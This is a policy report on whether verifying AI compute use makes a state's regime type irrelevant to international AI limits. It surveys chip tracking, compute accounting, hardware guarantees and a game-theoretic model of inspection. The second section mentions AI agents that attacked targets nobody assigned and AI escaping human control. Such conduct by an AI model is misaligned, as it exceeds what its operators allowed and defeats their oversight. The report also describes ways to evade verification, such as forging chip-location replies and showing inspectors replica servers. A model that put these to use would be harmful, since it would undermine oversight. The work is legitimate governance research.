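# Whether regime type still matters for AI restraint once compute use can be verified

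## The question and the claim to be tested

AI restraint is a limit that states agree to put on the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A typical proposal would cap the size of training runs, the long computations by which developers build a model. Any state that signs such a limit has to worry that the others will cheat, and that worry usually depends partly on who governs them. It may doubt that a dictator will keep an agreement, or that an elected government's promise will last beyond the next election. Researchers now propose ways to check how a state uses its AI chips. If the checks work, does it still matter whether the other states are democracies or autocracies?

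### Why rivals might limit AI, and why they would count chips

The case for restraint among rivals starts from dangers that cross borders. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to acquire and to AI systems that escape human control. A state that holds back alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same dangers from abroad. Baker and colleagues think the fear of falling behind was already shaping domestic policy by 2025, when lawmakers in Washington and Beijing appeared to be backing away from stricter AI rules.

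AI companies describe the same bind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of AI agents at his competitor OpenAI had attacked outside targets that nobody had assigned to them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

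The problem is harder between states because no common government can impose a standard on both. Shlomit Wagman (2026) describes how it affects each side in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. If American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones do not, Washington may lose a strategic advantage. If Beijing restrains its developers but believes that American laboratories are advancing in secret, it has a strong reason to defect. A government may also fear losing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists "regime stability" among the things that a rival's advanced AI could threaten.

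Most proposals for verifiable limits on AI would limit compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, measured in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). The reasons are largely physical. Baker and colleagues compare chips with the other things a large AI project needs: electricity has so many other uses that inspectors can learn little from it, and algorithms and stored data take up so little space that they are hard to find. Training a leading model, by contrast, occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the supply chain for these chips is narrow, which makes it easier to monitor.

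Compliance with a cap on compute can also be checked by arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand such chips running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the level (10²⁵) above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

The size of a training run is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart use it because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. Baker and colleagues expect any fixed cap to become easier to break over time, as chips become more numerous and better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. OpenAI would rather set thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But a state can check the perplexity only of models that have been disclosed, so if it fears secret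 projects, it still has to look for chips.

### Monitoring, verification and trust

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party does, while verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. For example, monitoring might produce a satellite photograph of a new data centre with cooling equipment for a hundred thousand chips. To verify whether the site is breaking the cap, an analyst would compare the photograph with the owner's declaration and the chip maker's sales records.

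A judgement about compliance can be more or less certain. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as tools that give one party "greater confidence" in another's compliance, and Baker and colleagues say that an inspecting state might settle for being 90 per cent sure. Even a correct judgement doesn't force anyone to comply. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the world's nuclear inspectorate, reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council, and enforcement is then up to governments.

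Trust means expecting the other side to comply even where nobody can check. Ronald Reagan's favourite Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", combines trust with verification. Scher and Thiergart offer "distrust and verify" as an alternative, and think strong verification is crucial in either case.

### What regime type covers

Regime type is the form of rule in a state, on a scale from democracy to autocracy. The scale combines at least four things. Electoral accountability is citizens' power to remove their rulers by voting. Freedom of information is the ability of journalists, employees and other citizens to find out what the government is doing and say so in public. Concentration of power is how few people can make a decision and carry it out without anyone being able to block them. The ruler's personal security is how safe the ruler is from losing office to a coup, a revolt or an assassin,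 and from prison or exile afterwards. Political scientists call the safety of a ruler or ruling group regime security. It is distinct from the safety of the country, since a foreign inspection could leave a country no weaker but put its ruler in much more danger.

The four usually occur together, but Singapore shows that they don't have to. It holds regular elections, and by most accounts the votes are counted honestly, yet the same party has won every election since 1959. The government licenses newspapers, and a 2019 law lets ministers order corrections to online statements they consider false. The ruling party dominates parliament, but no one has ruled for life. Power has passed between four prime ministers without a purge, and the first stayed in the cabinet for two decades after stepping down. Singapore therefore resembles a settled democracy in the ruler's security but not in freedom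 of information. A foreign inspector would be dealing with a government that has little reason to fear a coup, but an engineer who wanted to expose a violation might struggle to get the story into a newspaper.

Researchers mostly compress all this into scores. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts detailed questions about each country. A statistical model adjusts for experts who grade more harshly than others and combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1, with a margin of uncertainty. Polity, an older American dataset whose series ends in 2018, subtracts an autocracy score from a democracy score to place each country between −10 and +10; by convention, 6 or more counts as a democracy. Polity covers how chief executives gain power, what constrains them and how openly others can compete, but not press freedom. V-Dem publishes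 separate indices for elections, free expression and checks on the executive, so researchers can study each one separately. Neither dataset is designed to measure how safe a ruler is, so scholars use records of how leaders lost office and what happened to them next, such as the Archigos dataset. A finding that "autocracies" resist inspection does not show which of the four components is responsible if it is based on one overall score.

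### The substitution claim

Much of the distrust of autocracies comes from the fear that a ruler who answers to no voters, courts or newspapers can break his promises in secret. Verification lets other states rely on evidence instead of his word. This report tests the substitution claim, which holds that if the evidence is good enough, the ruler's honesty no longer matters, and neither does his regime type.

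Writers on AI tend to say this about trust and leave regime type implicit. Wagman argues that cooperation does not require trust and wants a pact designed to work without it. The blog Continuations argues that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either, yet nuclear verification has held for over fifty years. The example is an imperfect fit, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the blog cites requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons and does not require the two superpowers to open their arsenals. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that the United States and China could check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets, which would remove an old obstacle. The methods are unfinished, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that checks on AI work in data centres could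 be possible within a few years of serious effort.

Other writers doubt that states can do without trust. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines until confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Anthropic observes that earlier verification regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust", in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Amodei's plan separates partners by regime from the start, with one step for companies in democratic countries and another, "to the extent this is possible", for authoritarian governments. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so its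 view should be treated with some caution. Its argument is also about what the Party would do with powerful AI, whereas the substitution claim is about whether the Party would keep to a limit that others could check.

The claim sounds like a single idea. It needs five premises.

1. Monitoring can detect important violations in time. "In time" means before the cheat gains something that the others cannot undo. A forbidden training run on thousands of chips lasts for months, so inspectors have months to find it. A realistic way to hide that many chips for that long would count against the premise, and so would a way to get a dangerous result from far fewer. If the premise fails, the substitution claim is idle more than false, since verification never becomes good enough to replace anything.

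2. Any government that wants the deal will accept that monitoring. The damaging case would be a ruler who wanted the agreement, or the rewards that came with it, and still kept inspectors out because of what they might reveal to his enemies at home. A refusal proves little by itself. Militarily weak states have their own reason to hide things, whoever rules them, so the comparison to look for is with a democracy in an equally exposed position.

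3. What monitoring misses is no easier to hide under one regime than another. Three of the six "layers" of checking that Baker and colleagues propose run through people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. If engineers can talk safely in one country and go to prison for it in another, identical inspection rules will leave bigger gaps where people keep quiet. Democracies that ran large secret programmes for years would be evidence in the premise's favour.

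4. Observers will read the same evidence alike, whoever the suspect is. Baker and colleagues expect some findings to be ambiguous, and they list responses that range from a request for clarification, through focused investigation, to a demand that data centres pause and partial penalties. Somebody has to choose among these. The premise is in trouble if similar anomalies bring a polite question to a democracy and a penalty to an autocracy whose past record and capabilities are much the same.

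5. Verified restraint will last equally well under any regime. Inspectors can report that a state is leaving an agreement, but they cannot keep it in. A pattern of verified agreements ending sooner under one kind of government would count against the premise, whether the cause was an election that brought the treaty's opponents to power or a ruler who changed his mind with nobody able to stop him.

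The effect of a failed premise depends on which version of the claim one holds. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy are equal in military strength, chips and past conduct, and both are offered the same limit with the same inspections. Let G be the size of the difference between them in the chance that an agreement comes about and holds. The strong version says that verification makes regime type irrelevant, so that G is zero, and one clear failure among premises 2 to 5 is enough to refute it. The weak version says only that G is smaller with verification than without. Wagman's position in practice is closer to the weak version, since she calls perfect verification impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice.

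The weak version can hold despite several failures, but it could still be wrong. Without inspections, a nervous dictator can sign a limit as easily as any other ruler, but once inspections are required, signing means letting foreigners in. If only some rulers can risk that, regime type has less influence on whether states keep an agreement and more on whether they make one, and G might even grow.

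At the end of November 2026, no international limit on AI that included verification was in force. The closest was an understanding between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. It did not appear in any written statement after their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

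## What verifying compute use could and could not show

Nobody has yet had to verify a limit on AI, so the evidence on whether monitoring could catch important violations in time consists of designs, laboratory tests and counts of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), named after the kind of chip that does most AI work, divides the job into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep the chips they monitor within the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centres kept outside the system. Failure at any one task can let an important violation through. For example, even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not catch a rival training its model in an undeclared one.

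### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

The basic method is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre's operator logs what the chips did, inspectors check the log, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to conceal the use of a third of the site's capacity. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations, the operator would have to conceal only 3 per cent.

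Inspectors can check the log by re-running a random sample of the work on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. If a fraction p of the records is false, re-running k records gives a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of hitting at least one false record. With 3 per cent false, 100 checks give a 95 per cent chance. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would expose misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96 per cent confidence, however large the data centre is. The formula assumes that a false record always fails a re-run. That may not hold, because AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice, and Baker and colleagues say it is still an open problem how to recognise code and data written to pass a partial re-run.

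Re-running also cannot show that the log is complete, so inspectors need readings from the hardware itself to check this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a cable feeding a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model fitted only to the permitted work (idling, and running a finished model for users) then flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, half of them within about 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It outperformed earlier detectors against some disguises, but the test was small, with one chip, a tiny model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. The method also needs a trustworthy reference recording of the permitted work, which inspectors can make only with access to the operator's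 hardware. Kimpson found that a corrupted reference can cause the monitor to miss hidden training without any warning that it has failed.

Cankaya and colleagues would instead put a device on the data centre's external connections. As data passes, the device computes a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who later receives the data can check it against the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. Inspectors keep the hashes, and can later pick one and require the operator, who keeps the data, to submit the matching data for a confidential check. Passive optical splitters let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. A forbidden run could still take place inside the building, but the device is meant to stop its results from leaving through the wires unrecorded. The device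 is so far only a specification, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a sealed enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor, that monitors the first. All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way in or out. It uses a secret key to sign statements about what the AI chip has done. Software then combines the statements from many enclosures into a single claim, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, without revealing the exact number. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases the key and can also disable the AI chip. States could also program the processor to block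 forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Harack and colleagues combine several of these parts into one scheme. Call the state under inspection the Prover and the inspecting state the Verifier.

1. The Prover runs its work in its own data centre, on hardware that both sides have examined and continue to watch. For all the code, data and models involved, the hardware issues cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints of the kind just described. The Verifier receives only these.
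2. The Prover later sends the actual data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recompute the fingerprints. A match proves that the Prover has handed over the true data and not a harmless substitute.
4. The Verifier's tests run on the data inside the neutral centre, and only the result comes out. The Verifier can keep the content of its tests secret too, so that the Prover cannot prepare for them.

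The commitments could come from new devices in the network or from confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets an outsider confirm which code ran without seeing the data. Being able to prove what ran without disclosing the data would matter for bargaining as well as detection.

Parts of this already work. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how organisations could inspect code together and run it on private data without revealing the data to each other. He considers commercial confidential computing good enough for work of low or medium sensitivity. But the industry did not design it to withstand a great power, and he would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. In 2025 Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable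 with the tools then available, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) grades 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, no one has a working prototype of a tamper-resistant counter inside the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to 4 years, and deploying it widely another 4 years. Ansari argues, however, that a treaty only needs hardware that shows when somebody has tried to break it, which is closer to what nuclear inspectors rely on than hardware that nobody can break.

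How much regime type matters also depends on which verification methods become available first. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. They expect, however, that a determined state could get round the three technical layers (security features in the chip, network taps, and sensors such as Kimpson's) until research has advanced a good deal, while the three that rely on people could start with little preparation. So for the next few years, the most readily available methods are those that depend most on what people in the inspected country can safely say.

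Inspectors with enough access can do without some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text answers to users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a distributed training run. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the code. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that, if doubts remain, someone can always cut the power to a monitored site. On that basis they judge this task solvable. I think their engineering argument is sound, but it passes over the politics too quickly.

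The analysis leaves out legal and sovereignty obstacles. A state that lets foreigners work inside its data centres and switch the centres off has already made a concession that some governments might refuse to make.

### Bringing new chips under monitoring

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Distributed training may let many small sites work as one, so a search for large buildings could miss a large training run. Advanced chips are easier to track because they all come from a supply chain that depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its arrival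 in a monitored data centre. States would refuse transfers outside the system and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

All five of those companies are headquartered in democracies: the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Much of the tracking would therefore need little from an autocracy that buys its chips abroad. China is the important exception, because it has its own chip makers and would have to open their factories. Beijing might also doubt records kept by companies in countries close to Washington. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, but they think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Ansari warns that the industry is becoming less concentrated, over roughly the same years that the missing hardware would take to develop.

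Once a chip has arrived, inspectors need to know that it stays there. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare methods the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rate paper trails as weak, because people can forge documents, and on-site inspections as effective but intrusive. They also rate highly a method that needs no visit, in which trusted servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply together take no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

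The weak point is the secret key that signs the reply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart notes that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. It also says that inspectors could begin counting chips in person almost immediately. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, so it has a reason to find verification feasible.

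Visits can fail as well. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, in part by showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs. The accused were private individuals, and a government could put far more effort into deceiving inspectors.

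### Finding hidden capacity

Chips that already exist when an agreement starts are harder to account for. Most would be declared, and inspectors would have to look for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, use counts from a 2025 publication by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified the physical sites of only 15 per cent of all the chips, about 3 million, but it had looked only for large facilities. A wider search would find more, though Koopmanschap and Barten still expect on the order of a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

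Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and must shed nearly all of it as heat. In the one open study behind the estimate, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. Smaller sites have cooling equipment much like that of ordinary commercial buildings. They are also far more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers, but these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

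Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. To reach 10²⁷ within a year, a violator would need about 80,000 H100s, which is well within what satellites can usually find. Reaching 10²⁵ would take about 800, and 10²⁴ about 80. Progress in algorithms lowers the cap that states need. If the same dangerous model takes a tenth of the operations, the cap must be ten times lower, and inspectors have to find sites a tenth of the size. Better chips also make sites harder to find because they fit the same compute into less space. The premise that monitoring can detect important violations is therefore fairly strong for a high cap in the near future, and much weaker for a low one.

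Detection also has to come early enough to matter, and Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to estimate how early. In their model, an agreement is stable if three conditions hold: detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning the race to 75 per cent or less, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. As a rough check, let the agreement be worth 1, and defeat or catastrophe 0. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is nearly the same as keeping the agreement. If late detection raised the chance of winning to 90 per cent, cheating would be worth about 1.2. The inputs are guesses about what governments believe and want, and the model cannot show that any method would detect cheating early enough to keep the chance of winning at or below 75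 per cent.

A ban on research would be harder to verify than a cap on training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers agreements that forbid work on better algorithms, since such work would otherwise weaken any cap. He cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with the capacity of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. That is one ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ cap, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

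Many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so a covert team might eventually need a big run to test its results. If it used a monitored cluster, inspectors could review the code for unfamiliar methods. Research also needs people, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands can advance the frontier, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. Watching them would help less if AI systems took over the research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any staff.

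### What each method needs from the inspected society

Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification, which a state can do alone, from cooperative verification, in which the inspected state takes part. Regime type can matter wherever a method needs access, staff or informants, so the table sorts the methods by what the inspected society must provide.

| Method | What the inspected society has to provide | Readiness in 2026 |
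|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | In use; reliable for large sites |
| Interception and other signals intelligence | Nothing willingly | In use; reach mostly secret |
| Chip tracking at foreign factories | Nothing, unless it makes its own chips | Feasible; no international system |
| Location checks by reply time | Chips that stay connected and reply | Possible within about a year; doubtful against a major state |
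| Electricity records | Cooperation from utilities | Available; weak for small sites |
| On-site inspection | Entry to buildings | Ready; open to deception |
| Sensors, network taps and flexHEGs | Entry, and devices on its hardware | Sensors in early laboratory tests; the others are designs |
| Re-running work in a neutral data centre | Code, data and models, under seal | Related methods demonstrated; no neutral centre |
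| Permits and company reports | Officials and companies that publish | In use where the records exist |
| Interviews, informants and whistleblowers | People able and willing to talk | Ready; results uncertain |

Methods that need no help from the inspected society can reveal buildings, power supplies and purchases, but much less about what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues doubt that even spying and hacking could give a state reliable, continuing knowledge of all the work in a rival's data centres. A state that relied on these methods alone might be able to enforce a ban on large undeclared data centres, but it could not enforce a cap on training runs inside declared ones without entry, which a government can refuse.

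Covert projects pose a different problem because inspectors have no declared site to enter. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. Both can depend on people inside the country, who face very different risks under different governments.

Another country can search public records unilaterally, but only if somebody in the inspected country has published them. Epoch used permits and company documents alongside satellite images to confirm what it had found. A government that keeps such records secret makes the same search harder without breaking any rule. Such secrecy may help explain why Epoch could attribute 1.1 million chips to China but not trace them to particular companies. US export controls may be another reason, since a company that has bought smuggled chips will keep quiet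 about them under any government.

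## Why proof of compliance can endanger the state that gives it

A government that keeps all its promises about AI chips may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out, because while checking the chips they may learn things that would help its enemies win a war or bring down its ruler. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* and call it the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it leaves the state vulnerable.

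Coe and Vaynman also give the most exact statement of the substitution claim. With enough monitoring, they write, "it does not matter whether either side has revisionist interests", meaning ambitions to overturn the existing order. Their statement is about intentions rather than regimes, but if a ruler's intentions don't matter, it is hard to see why how he came to power should.

### How the model works

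State B could arm itself, and state A wants to stop it. In an AI agreement, arming would mean secretly training a model above the cap. The two states are also bargaining over something they both want, such as territory or influence. Each period has four steps.

1. A offers B a share of whatever is in dispute, or else takes costly action against B. Costly action can be anything from building up its own arms to sanctions, air strikes, a covert attempt to overthrow B's government or an invasion.
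2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring or stay closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to try to arm. An attempt costs money and may fail, in which case B has to try again later.
4. A receives a signal that may reveal the attempt. The signal can miss cheating but never points to cheating where there was none.

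Even if B stays closed, A can learn something from satellites, intercepted messages and spies. If B opens up, A can also draw on inspectors and information from B itself. B faces a trade-off because opening up may also improve A's chances in a conflict between them.

Without a deal, B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that B is not trying to hide its arms programme, since A already expects it to arm. A state may therefore refuse to admit inspectors even if it has no wrongdoing to hide.

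In a deal, B gives up arming and A offers it a larger share in return. B will keep its side if cheating does not pay, which is the case when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλW.

- δ is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with this one, a little less than 1.
- λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
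- S is the surplus, or what the two states together save by avoiding the arms race or war that would follow if the deal broke down.
- k is what one attempt costs B.
- W is how much better off B would be after arming successfully than under punishment.

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is its expected loss, since S is the most that A can offer as a reward and B forfeits the reward if A learns of the cheating. A learns of it by detecting a failed attempt, or when an attempt succeeds, because B will then want to use its new strength in bargaining. But a state that had secretly trained a forbidden model might prefer to keep it secret, in which case monitoring would have to be better than the formula suggests.

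### When a deal is always possible

Suppose first that monitoring reveals whether B is arming and nothing else that A could use. Coe and Vaynman prove that the two states can then always reach a deal (Corollary 2). Arms races and wars are expensive, so both states can be better off without them. A can pass part of the saving to B and threaten to stop if it catches B cheating. If A cannot detect cheating well enough for this threat to work, B can admit enough inspectors to make it work. B will do so because the deal makes it better off and the inspections, by assumption, carry no risk. Detection does not have to be perfect, because a moderate chance of losing the reward can be enough to deter cheating.

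This is true even if B could arm quickly and gain a decisive advantage. With perfect monitoring, A loses nothing by signing, because it would notice the attempt at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal.

"Always" is probably too strong for AI, however. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short, so that B cannot get far before A has a chance to react. That fits a months-long training run better than a sudden algorithmic breakthrough. They also treat arming as pure waste, and acknowledge in a footnote that they leave out limits that sacrifice civilian benefits, such as a ban on all motor vehicles to keep armies from mechanising. A cap on training is a limit of this kind, since the forbidden models might also have designed drugs or written software. The more civilian benefit the two states give up, the smaller S becomes and the less B has to lose by cheating.

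### When inspectors learn too much

Suppose that inspectors also pick up information that A could use against B. More openness then makes it harder for B to cheat, but it also makes attacking B more attractive to A. B would cheat if monitoring fell below some minimum level, and A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal if monitoring rose above some maximum. Corollary 3 covers cases where satellites and spies alone cannot reach the minimum. A deal is then possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum, because otherwise any inspections that would satisfy A are unsafe for B.

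The maximum exists because A cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors find. B can also leave the deal by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If what A could get by attacking an exposed B and what B could get by expelling the inspectors add up to more than there is to share, no offer will keep both states in the deal.

Coe and Vaynman found that officials in very different states worried that proving compliance could endanger their country. They studied Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. By their count, these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors, but democratic Britain also resisted inspection between the wars. These case studies can show that officials had this worry, but not how often it prevented a deal.

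### A worked example

Coe and Vaynman give no numbers, so the values below are invented for this report. Let δ = 0.95, S = 4, k = 0.2 and W = 10. With that δ, everything in dispute is worth 20 over time, so a deal saves a fifth of it. If λ = 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.7 and the left-hand side is 3.8 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), so B will comply only if τ is at least 0.31. If B can arm faster, so that λ = 0.4, τ must be at least 0.91.

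Suppose also that an open state can safely accept monitoring up to τ = 0.8, but a closed state only up to 0.25. The table compares the two states as other conditions change.

| Situation | λ | S | W | τ needed | Open state (ceiling 0.8) | Closed state (ceiling 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 0.31 | Can sign | Cannot sign |
| Arming is faster | 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 0.91 | Cannot sign | Cannot sign |
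| Arming is slower | 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 0.11 | Can sign | Can sign |
| Restraint costs more civilian benefit | 0.2 | 3 | 10 | 0.50 | Can sign | Cannot sign |
| Successful arming is worth less | 0.2 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 | Can sign | Can sign |

The difference between the two states affects the outcome only at intermediate arming speeds. With S = 4 and W = 10, the open state can sign and the closed state cannot when λ is between about 0.17 and 0.37. Both can sign if arming is slower than that, and neither can if it is faster.

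The last row may matter most for AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the trade-off makes arms control unlikely for AI in general, but that states could still control the development of superintelligence under a less-than-ideal trade-off. This could happen, for example, if governments came to believe that a race to superintelligence would endanger the winner too. W would then fall, and even a closed state might be able to accept the little monitoring still needed.

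The numbers illustrate only the direction of the effects. A λ of 0.2 or 0.4 is too high for the model's short periods, and the example holds the punishment values, S and W, fixed. In the full model, S and W would change with λ and τ, and the ceilings would fall as arming became faster.

### How regime type affects the ceiling

Coe and Vaynman compare two hypothetical states. In one, a free press reports on the economy, the armed forces and politics, and civilian companies own the sites that inspectors would visit. Inspectors would learn little there that foreigners could not already read. In the other, the government controls the press, and the military runs the sites and helps protect the government from domestic enemies. Inspectors there might discover how many weapons the army has, how weak the economy is or whether officers are disloyal. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" with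 the weapons under inspection.

In the model, regime type matters because of what else an inspector would see. A closed state that fully intended to comply would still have the lower ceiling on monitoring, and might have to turn down a deal it wanted. This directly challenges the premise that any government that wants an agreement will accept the monitoring.

How much outsiders can see without the state's help also matters. Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to be easier between two open societies, because each can learn more about the other from a distance. A closed state needs more inspection to reach the same τ, but it can safely allow less.

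But their contrast combines several factors that can vary independently, including press freedom, which is part of regime type, and ownership of the building, which is not. An elected government can put its AI cluster on an air base, and a dictatorship can leave its cluster with a company that also hosts video games. Coe and Vaynman's account of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suggests that the site can matter as much as the regime. Iran accepted thorough monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. Inspections of the bases could have shown the United States what to bomb in a later war, whereas inspections of the reactors and centrifuge plants could reveal fewer other secrets.

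The model fits the ruler's personal security less well because it has only two players and so can represent only coups that A sponsors. An inspector's findings might also help plotters who have no foreign backer, which gives an insecure ruler another reason to refuse inspection. The ceiling for such a ruler is probably lower than the model implies.

### Technology with civilian uses

How much inspectors see depends on the technology as well as the state. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect a violation, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail when both conditions hold, a combination they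 call the "dead zone".

Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 technologies, some at more than one stage in their history, for a total of 29 cases. Five fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems. Nuclear technology is also hard to sort into military and civilian, but it has few uses, so an inspector at a power reactor learns little about the state's army. They think this helps explain why so many states accepted nuclear inspections. They did the grading themselves, and five cases are few, but the pattern fits the theory well.

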